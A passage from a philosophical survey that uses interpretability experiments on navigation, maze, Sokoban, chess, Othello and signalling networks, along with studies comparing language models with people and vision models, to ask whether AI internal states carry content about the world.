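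The network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step. A probe could be used to predict from this memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last move had ended in a collision. The agent had no collision sensor and could detect a collision only from having moved less than usual. Agents without memory almost never reached the target. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of travel, so the agents were using information from hundreds of steps earlier.

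To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it at the end of a trip into a second agent, which they had trained to start with such a memory, and sent that agent over the same route. It scored 85.0% and avoided many of the first agent's detours. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored only about 13 points lower, so not all of this improvement came from the memory. The researchers also moved an untrained network along the same path, and its memory helped no more than an empty one. The trained agent's memory helped just as much on the way back from the target to the start, as one would expect of a map but not of a list of moves to repeat.

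The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory. They recovered the agent's past positions less accurately for the loops it had made while looking for a way through. The memory seems to keep what matters for reaching the target and lose much of the rest, as would be expected on a theory that ties content to goals.

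The results are good evidence that the memory carries information about the layout of the house and that another agent can learn to use it. It is less clear whether the first agent uses it as a map. Shortening its memory makes it worse at navigating, but a long record of collisions might help it navigate even without a map. A more direct test would be to alter the memory so that it indicated a doorway on the left, and see whether the agent went there. The drawn floor plans don't help much with this question. When an agent had followed one wall, the drawing network often added a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. If there was no second wall, the mistake might have come from what the drawing network had learned about typical houses, not from the agent's memory.

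Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sight allows easier solutions, and that the blind agents had to remember walls because they couldn't see them. So richer perception doesn't necessarily lead to richer internal representations. But the blind agents do perceive a little, since their motion sensor registers when a wall stops them.

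### Cheese, yellow or a corner

The blind agents' memories are hard to edit because nobody knows which numbers stand for which wall. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that was easier to edit in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained this network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It receives a small colour picture of a whole maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right or stay put. During training, it earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

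When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner where cheese used to be. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The agent's choice depended partly on how close the cheese looked in the picture, not just on how many steps away it was.

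About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high wherever the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. They then set just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese steered the agent more reliably than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

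The network therefore uses these channels to determine where it goes. One could describe the content of a peak in a channel as "cheese here", "yellow here" or "the usual place is here".

The channels' peaks move with the cheese even when it is far from the corner, so the channels aren't about the cheese's usual place. When the agent goes to the corner instead, the channels may still be accurate about where the cheese is, and the error may occur between the channels and the agent's choice of action. Mini and colleagues say that the network has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. If training determines the agent's goals, the trips to the corner are failures, because the agent was never rewarded for reaching the corner without the cheese.

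It is harder to rule out that the cheese channels represent yellow. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its states may have been about yellow, but they could also have been about the line, in which case the agent mistook the gem for the line, as a person might mistake a fox for a dog. Editing the cheese channels doesn't settle the question either, because the first agent should go to the edited place whether the channels represent cheese or yellow.

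According to teleosemantics, the content depends instead on why the behaviour earned reward in training, as with the agent that approaches green patches. The game rewards the agent for reaching the square with the goal object, regardless of the object's colour, which favours "cheese" over "yellow". However, cheese in this game has very few properties besides its appearance and the reward it brings, so "the thing that brings the reward" would describe the content equally well.

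Later studies have varied colour and shape more systematically. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents on many pairs of lines and gems in different colours. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have goal objects in three colours and four shapes during training, with a fourth colour and two more shapes reserved for testing. In mazes like these, researchers can reward an agent for reaching objects of one colour whatever their shape, or the reverse. The agent's history of rewards would then distinguish contents that always went together in the cheese maze.

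The channels might also carry a command to go somewhere instead of registering what is there. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent much more likely to do so. This fits the idea that the activations register the presence of cheese, since registering it twice adds no information, whereas one might expect a stronger command to have a stronger effect. This is only slight evidence, because networks often respond unevenly to such changes.

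### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. Its training rewarded it for getting boxes onto targets. The agent is "model-free", which means its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions. Its input is a grid of codes for what is on each square, rather than a picture.

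Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would keep track of the direction from which it will next enter each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square, if it will do either. They trained probes to read these two facts off the activations at the corresponding position in the network. The probes did far better than similar probes trained on the input alone. When plotted on the board, their predictions looked like routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes abandoned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes became better at predicting what it would do, which suggests it used the time to improve its plan.

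For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" at each square on the short route, and the pattern for the direction leading into the long route at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with patterns from random probes. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

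| Pattern added | Network layer | Patterns from trained probes | Patterns from random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will go | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Where a box will go | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often in some layers, though results varied widely between random probes, but the trained patterns did better in every case. The agent also began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the point in training when probes could first decode its plans well.

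Fire causes smoke, but a push that won't happen for another ten moves can't cause these activations. The activations correlate with the later push only because the network uses them to choose its moves. Like the place cells for locations on a rat's path that fired before it set off, they concern something that hasn't happened yet.

This makes it natural to call them representations, but they could be predictions or instructions. Changing the activations changes the route, so they must help cause the push rather than merely predict it. A person's plan to take the eight o'clock train guides what she does, and she also relies on it as a prediction when she arranges to be met. The agent's plans may likewise be both instructions and predictions.

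*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined an agent with the same kind of architecture and found channels that represent the tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. It then traced how the network's connections extend a path from one square to the next. This comes closer to showing how the rest of the network uses the states that make up a plan.

### Chess concepts learned without human games

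The Sokoban researchers probed for states they expected any planner to need. In chess, researchers can also look for concepts that people developed over centuries. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes the current position and the previous seven as input, and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. AlphaZero uses both outputs to search through possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to match the moves the search favored and the actual result.

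McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, collected human chess concepts that a program can calculate, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, how safe a king is, and the chess program Stockfish's overall score for a position. They trained probes to predict these concepts from the network's activations on positions from human games, at many points during AlphaZero's training. For numerical concepts, they measured success by r², which is 1 if the probe predicts every value perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

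Probes of AlphaZero predicted the Stockfish score poorly early in training, but in the later layers they reached an r² above 0.75 after 64,000 of the million training steps. Many other concepts began to appear after about 32,000 steps, around the time that AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing quickly. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and did so better in the later layers, so the network must have been computing this rather than just passing it on from the input. Other concepts, including several about pawns, never became easy to read.

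McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the Stockfish probe's prediction was furthest from the true score. In all 12 of these where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave out such captures because the program searches through exchanges of pieces before it uses a score. AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself. So the state the probe found seems to be about how good the position is for White once it is White's turn to capture, not about the Stockfish score. In this way, a probe trained to find one content can find a state with a slightly different one.

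McGrath and colleagues say that their probes show correlation, not causation, and that it would be hard to intervene on a concept in chess. For example, if a queen can't move without exposing its own king to check, changing the position so that nobody can capture the queen will usually change several other concepts as well. Editing the activations instead might put the network into a state that no real position would produce. The evidence that AlphaZero uses these states is therefore weaker than the evidence for the agents in the maze and in Sokoban. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, checked that another AI system could learn them, and had four leading grandmasters study positions that illustrated them.

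AlphaZero is still a useful test case for the view that machines get content only from us. The network that learned to write favourable or unfavourable reviews was trained on text by people who held those opinions. People gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, but no examples of their opinions about it. If its state for a threatened queen has content, that content came from playing games and winning or losing them. Queens exist only because of human conventions, and someone who ties content to communication could raise this as an objection. But a system can learn about something conventional without communicating about it, as a dog does when it learns which days the postman comes.

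### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

One can ask what an agent must have learned to behave as it does, without looking inside it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building an internal picture. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that seems to rule this out for agents that can achieve a wide range of long-term goals.

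By a world model they mean an estimate, for every state s, action a and possible next state s′, of the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and at least two actions. It is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the complete state of its environment. Given a goal and what has happened so far, it always chooses the same action.
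- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences.
- The agent achieves each of these goals at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The number δ is its failure rate.

The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained. It shows how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices alone by offering it a series of bets. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time. A robot must push the door ten times, closing it after each success, and it can achieve its goal in two ways: either the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's actions show which of the two it is pursuing.

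If r is 0, a good robot will bet on more than r openings. It will still do so when r is 6, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%. When r is 7, it will switch to the other bet, because the chance of at most seven openings is 62%. An observer who sees a perfect robot switch at 7 can work out, without seeing anyone push the door, that it opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the range would be only about one percentage point wide. A less than perfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

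Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with up to 11 subgoals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so for goals with up to 1,001 subgoals, also has an error of at most 0.07. An agent that can manage very long goals must therefore have picked up accurate information about its environment even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in a thousand times, the bound for 101 subgoals and a failure rate of 10% is about 0.005, which is five times the true probability.

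The theorem does not apply to an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action. Suppose that such an agent aims to turn on a light, and that one button does this with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. Its best choice is the first button, and it would be the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. An observer can therefore tell from its choice which button is better, but not the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from the choices of such agents.

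They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) points out that the theoretical results also apply to an agent's own goals, such as satisfying curiosity. This matters to people who suspect that an agent's internal states can't have content if its goals are really its designers'.

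### Why an extractable model is not yet a representation

Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows that a model exists in the agent's policy (the rule that connects situations and goals with actions), but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A policy could be an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. The method would recover the door's probability from this table just as it would from a robot, yet no entry is about that probability. The information is in the pattern across all the entries, and the system looks up only one entry at a time.

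They argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy depends on its activations. But the method needs the agent's choices for many goals, and the agent pursues only one at a time. The information could be spread across the network's connections without any state that represents the fact that the door opens 70% of the time. For a state to represent this, some part of the system would have to use the state because of its relation to the door.

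The standard of correctness is also missing. The theorem compares the recovered probabilities with the true ones, and a gap between them may reflect only how little the agent's choices reveal, rather than a mistake by the agent. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers what the agent takes the probabilities to be, which could be wrong. But this variant assumes that the agent has a world model and mostly acts on it, so it can't show that the agent has one.

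A state can also have content without a world model in this sense. The frog's state may be about flies even if the frog is as short-sighted as the agent with the two buttons. But the theorem does show that long-term goals require a lot of information about the world. This is a good reason to look for internal states that carry that information and to test whether the agent uses them, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

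Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, use a method that falls between these two. They studied an agent in the survival game Crafter. Part of the agent estimates how much future reward it will get. The researchers changed only one detail of a situation and recorded how the estimate changed. They conclude that with enough training the estimates come to reflect a model of the game. The method shows which details raise or lower the estimate, but because it changes the input, it doesn't identify an internal state that carries the information.

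### Agents rewarded only for being understood

All these agents had a goal besides communicating, as in Lewis's signalling game, where the point of the signal was to get food. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied agents rewarded only for successful communication, using a game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced. Two networks, a sender and a receiver, see the same two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. Only the sender knows which is the target, and it sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver has to use the symbol to pick the target. If it succeeds, both networks get a reward of 1.

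The networks receive a list of features extracted from the photographs by another network that had learned to recognise kinds of objects, so information about beavers is readily available to them. In a second version of the game, the sender and receiver see different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. The sender might see one beaver and the receiver another, which should make a signal for beavers in general more useful.

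Bouchacourt and Baroni compared how the networks represented a large collection of photographs. They calculated how similar each pair of photographs was according to the sender's activations, the receiver's activations and the input features, then correlated the results. After successful training on the first version, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but the correlation of each with the input was only 0.33. The networks' representations matched each other closely but had lost much of the input's information about kinds of things. In both networks, two photographs of avocados that were very similar in the input became quite dissimilar, and photographs of a cabin in a field and of a telephone became nearly identical.

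The researchers then replaced the photographs' features with random numbers. Guessing would be right half the time, but networks trained on the first version were right 95% of the time, and networks trained on the second version 87% of the time. For more than 99% of the random pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the researchers made the other member of the pair the target. The networks were apparently comparing the two inputs on some low-level feature instead of naming what was in either of them.

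The symbols still have content. The receiver uses them, and training kept the code because it led to correct choices, so they have a function according to teleosemantics. But their content would be something like "the target is the one with more of this feature". If a symbol meant "beaver", using it for random numbers would be a mistake, and that mistake would not explain why the receiver still succeeded. So perception and successful communication were not enough here to produce states about the things in the pictures.

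This may have happened because the game was too easy, rather than because its goal was communicative, since any difference between two inputs is enough to tell them apart. The second version gave the networks more reason to group beavers together, and photographs of the same kind of thing stayed closer together than in the first version, though not as close as in the input. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) explores what makes messages reflect the objects in images, using a game in which the receiver must find the target among 128 images. It points out that networks can also win such games by turning the fine detail of an image into an arbitrary code, regardless of what the image shows.

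If the receiver had to give each animal the right food, it would have a non-communicative goal, and its reward would depend on telling beavers from other animals. But such goals don't guarantee the intended content either, since the maze agent learned to head for a corner. In both cases, training favoured whatever was enough to earn the reward.

### The agents compared

These agents all have both perception and a goal other than communication, so experiments on them can't show whether either alone would be enough for internal states to have content. But if the maze network's channels or the Sokoban agent's plans have content, it is hard to claim that an internal state needs communication to have it.

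| Agent | Perception | Non-communicative goal | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind navigator (Wijmans and colleagues) | Its own movement only | Reach a point in a house | None |
| Maze network (Mini and colleagues) | Picture of the whole maze | Reach the cheese | None |
| Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | Coded grid of the whole board | Get the boxes onto the targets | None |
| AlphaZero (McGrath and colleagues) | Coded chess positions | Win games | None |
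| Image signallers (Bouchacourt and Baroni) | Features of photographs | None | The only source of reward |

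## Experiments on models trained only on text, and on people who lack a sense

The maze and Sokoban agents received pictures or codes that showed their surroundings, and training rewarded them for reaching things. A text-only model receives words or other symbols that someone else produced, and until its developers train it further, its only goal is to predict the next one. Experiments on such models can therefore show how much a system can learn about the world from text. People blind from birth offer a partial comparison, since they learn about colour without seeing it.

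### A network that learned Othello from transcripts

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the legal moves depend on the position and colour of every disc.

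Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games. A transcript lists the squares played, such as D6 or F4, in order. The model had a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. Nobody told it the rules, that the squares form a grid, or that discs have colours. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games between people.

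The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after training on the random games. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with different weights, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. A more complex probe can compute some of the board state itself, but these evidently computed little of it, because the same kind of probe was wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network.

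In the interventions, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc there as the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have learned what to do with them from examples. The average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

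Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had done badly. The probes had been trained to tell black discs from white, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, against about 75% for black and white. Interventions also became simpler. Adding one fixed pattern of numbers at each layer changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding a different pattern erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

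The researchers first looked for one content and found a closely related one, as happened with AlphaZero and the Stockfish score. "Mine" is a loose name for what they found, because the network predicts both players' moves and plays for neither. The state seems to be about whoever moves next.

The network doesn't always depend on a complete board. In the second half of a game, it often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a simpler method for late positions, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still changed its predictions as expected there, so it seems to use both methods.

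### Why predicting text might favour tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the Othello network to support what they call the argument from pre-training, the stage at which a model learns only to predict the next token. They start from the fact that there are far more ways of describing situations than there are situations. Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 sentence patterns that mention a country and its capital. A model could memorise all 200,000 resulting sentences, or it could learn 200 pairs and 1,000 patterns. Learning the pairs and patterns would mean learning 1,200 things instead of 200,000, and would also let the model handle sentences it had never seen. Similarly, many different orders of play lead to the same Othello board, so a network that works out the board needs to learn which moves are legal on each board rather than after each sequence of moves.

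They connect this with a result by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, who showed that training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text. With a suitable code, the number of bits needed to store a token is about

−log₂ P(token given the text so far)

where P is the probability that the model assigns. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Making the actual tokens more probable therefore makes the stored text shorter. If a hidden cause such as a board shaped the text, keeping track of that cause is often the cheapest way to store the text, and training should favour states that do so.

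On a teleosemantic theory, if training kept a state because it tracked something, that state can have the function of tracking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the network's immediate function is to predict tokens, but they think it can acquire further functions that concern the world, because it predicts tokens by tracking the world. They claim this only for limited domains. Othello has fixed rules and a fixed set of squares and pieces, whereas ordinary writing contains jokes, lies and mistakes, and describes an unlimited variety of things.

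Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, are more optimistic about ordinary language, because people have already done much of the compressing. Few of us could have invented number words, but we learn them easily once they exist, and people without them struggle to represent exact quantities even in a society that uses numbers. A vocabulary contains thousands of such ready-made distinctions. Lupyan et al. argue that a powerful enough system trained to predict text will also learn much of the structure behind it, including perceptual and causal relations. They describe what it learns as the world through human eyes. That qualification seems right, since text contains the most information about the things people notice and mention.

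The compression argument gives a reason to expect states that track hidden causes, but doesn't guarantee them. Training may instead produce something simpler, as it apparently did in the Othello network for late positions. The causes that shape a text also include the writer's mistakes and habits, such as mentioning Australia with Sydney.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a goal from its prompt. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few colour words paired with the colours' numerical coordinates, then asked for the coordinates of another named colour. Whether the answer is right depends on the colour, not on what people usually write next. But nothing rewards or corrects the model while it answers. To support their suggestion, Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to show that the model's processing of the examples selects among its states as learning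 does, not just that the examples affect its answer.

### Board or transcript?

A sceptic can accept every result about the Othello network and still say that its states are about patterns in transcripts. The rules and the list of moves together determine the colour of every disc, so "the disc on E6 is white" and "these moves would leave a white disc on E6" are true of exactly the same transcripts. An intervention that changes one therefore changes the other.

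The version that learned from random games is a particularly awkward case, because a program generated those games and the only boards were in its memory. The championship games were played on real boards, but the probes were less accurate on the network that learned from them, with an error rate of 9.4% at best.

Transcripts that contain errors could help distinguish the two readings. Suppose a clerk sometimes writes down the wrong square while the players continue on the real board. Later moves will then often be illegal on the board that the transcript describes. Researchers could train a network on many such transcripts and test it on a new one. If the activations continued to match the board produced by the written moves, the network would be tracking the transcript. If they switched to the real board once later moves had revealed the mistake, and the predictions changed accordingly,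 it would be tracking the game behind the transcript. Williams's proposed test on capital cities has the same aim, since it compares the real pattern of countries and capitals with the pattern of words that occur together.

The second result would rule out the simplest sceptical view, that the network only summarises what is written. It wouldn't rule out the view that the state is about whatever makes the rest of the transcript likely. Suppose the clerk makes a mistake that no later move exposes. The network's state will then match the transcript and not the board. This makes the state wrong if it is about the board, but not if it is about what the clerk will write next. The network's activations and predictions are the same on both views, so no further measurement of the network will decide between them.

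Whether the state is about the board or the transcript depends on what the state is for. It improved the network's predictions because it matched the board, and the board limited what the players could do. One can say that the state's function concerns the transcript, since training rewarded only correct predictions of it, but this leaves out why the state helped. A frog's state can be about flies although evolution favoured it only for helping frogs to survive and reproduce. By the same reasoning, a state can be about a board although training favoured it only for predicting moves. This makes the board reading quite plausible for a network that learned from real games, but the argument relies on a theory of content as well as on the experiments.

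### How people and models rate the same words

Ordinary language has no equivalent of an Othello board that researchers can check square by square. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. The human ratings came from two collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500.

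Seven of the scales measure how good or bad a thing is, how exciting it is, how much control it makes one feel, how big it is, how strongly people associate it with men or women, how concrete it is and how easy it is to imagine. These seven don't directly concern the senses or movement. Six other scales measure how much people experience the thing through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight or sensations inside the body. The last five measure how much they experience it through actions of the feet and legs, hands and arms, mouth and throat, the rest of the head, or the torso.

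The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM 2 and Gemini from Google. At first, the OpenAI models kept answering that they couldn't experience anything because they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much humans experience each thing.

The models' ratings matched people's best on whether things are good or bad. On this scale, the correlation with the average human ratings was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean that both sets of ratings put the words in the same order. For how exciting things are, the correlation was 0.64 for both models. Correlations were generally much lower on the scales for the senses and movement.

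People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely pairs of people agreed. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no good evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Images in training | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
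|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two models without images didn't match people on any scale for the senses or movement. The overall pattern stayed much the same when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was, so the weakness wasn't confined to concrete words or to abstract ones.

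Xu and colleagues also looked at all the scales of one type together, because two things can be alike in one respect and different in others. People might rate pasta and roses equally high for smell, but pasta is much more like noodles than like roses. The researchers compared how people and models arranged words by overall similarity. The OpenAI models matched people only slightly less closely on the senses than on the general scales, but far less closely on movement. The Google models matched people far less closely on both. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that representing actions may depend more on having a body.

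To estimate the effect of images, they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM 2. The newer models tended to improve more on scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between scales for the OpenAI models, but only 26% for the Google models.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on images, because the companies also changed other things between models and didn't publish the details. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Images are unlikely to explain that improvement, because people's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for sight. Gemini's training also included images, but it fell short by 5.03. In a further check, Xu and colleagues tested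 DeepSeek-V3, a newer model that processes only text, and it did about as well as GPT-4. Better learning from text may therefore account for much of GPT-4's improvement.

The models in the main comparison date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The models also weren't trained only to predict text. GPT-3.5, for example, was further trained on people's judgements. Xu and colleagues doubt that this affected their main findings but acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of the different kinds of training.

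The questions are also about how people experience things. A model that underestimates how much people experience flowers through smell is wrong about that experience, but its states for "flower" could still be about flowers, just as a person can have beliefs about flowers while misjudging what other people would say about them. The low scores are therefore evidence that the models lack some information about the senses and movement, but not that their states have no content.

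High scores are also hard to interpret. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott points out that a test of a text-only model must put both the question and the answer into words. If that is possible, a model might learn to give the right answers from words alone, whatever people rely on to answer. Languages also differ in what their text leaves out. English speakers name smells less consistently than things they see, but speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers, name both equally consistently. A model trained on enough Jahai might know more about smells than one trained on English, without being any closer to perceiving them.

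### Matching words with pictures

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, comparing the activations of 14 language models with those of 14 vision models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's activations over many pictures, and a language model's activations for the concept's name over sentences from Wikipedia. This gave them one set of points for pictures and another for words.

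They used 70% of the concepts to find the rotation that best lined up the two collections. They then applied it to the remaining pictures and checked whether the right word, out of 79,059 candidates, was nearby. A rotation doesn't change the distances within a collection, so it can succeed with new concepts only if the two collections are already arranged similarly.

In the best cases, the right word was among the nearest 100 for about 64% of the concepts, compared with 0.15% for random guessing and 0.61% for matching concepts only by the length and frequency of their names. The right word was among the nearest ten for at most about 20% of the concepts. Larger language models generally did better. The results also depended on how varied a concept's pictures were, how many meanings its name had and how common it was.

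A region of 100 words can include words with unrelated meanings. In one example, the pictures show a kind of palm tree, and the nearest words include "royal palm" and "coconut palm", but also "palais", "palazzi", "palatial" and "paladins". The language model seems to have grouped these partly by spelling. The example counts as a success because the tree's name is in the region, but it is weak evidence for a shared concept of palm trees.

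Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues argue that if models trained separately on text and on images have similar arrangements, this must be because both model the world, provided that the vision models learned without human labels. The vision models that matched best don't meet this condition, because they learned from pictures that people had sorted into named categories. Those that learned only to fill in missing parts of pictures matched less well, although still far better than chance. Even their training data isn't independent of human interests, because people decide what to photograph.

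In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models of text and images are converging on a single representation of reality as they improve. To measure this, they take a picture with its caption, find the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and count how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists.

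*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on how many pictures there are to choose from. With 1,024 pictures, the lists shared 13.5% of their members. With 15 million, they shared only 0.8%, though that is still far more than expected by chance. Given a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small collection, but in a large one the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Two vision models agreed about as well in the large collection as in the small one. Koepke and colleagues conclude that models of text and images share broad categories but organise the details differently.

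Researchers disagree about whether better language models will close the gap. Koepke and colleagues find that the improvement has levelled off in recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between text and images remains well below agreement within either. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that, after correcting for network size, the trend towards a similar overall arrangement disappears but agreement about close neighbours remains. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that the mismatch comes from the data, so larger models won't remove it. A lasting mismatch needn't conflict with the success of the rotation, which put many pictures in roughly the right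 region but seldom next to the right word.

None of these comparisons tests whether a language model uses the similarity. Researchers find the rotation themselves, and the language model has no access to the pictures. If its words for animals are arranged much as pictures of animals are, this could be why it completes sentences about animals well, or it could be a by-product of something else. To find out, researchers would have to disturb the arrangement and see whether the model got worse at tasks that depend on how animals look.

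### People who learn about colour without seeing it

People blind since birth can learn about appearances from others. Xu and colleagues cite three studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts, and responded to them, much as sighted people do. Colour is a good test case because no other sense detects it. A blind person can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, but has to learn from other people that it is red.

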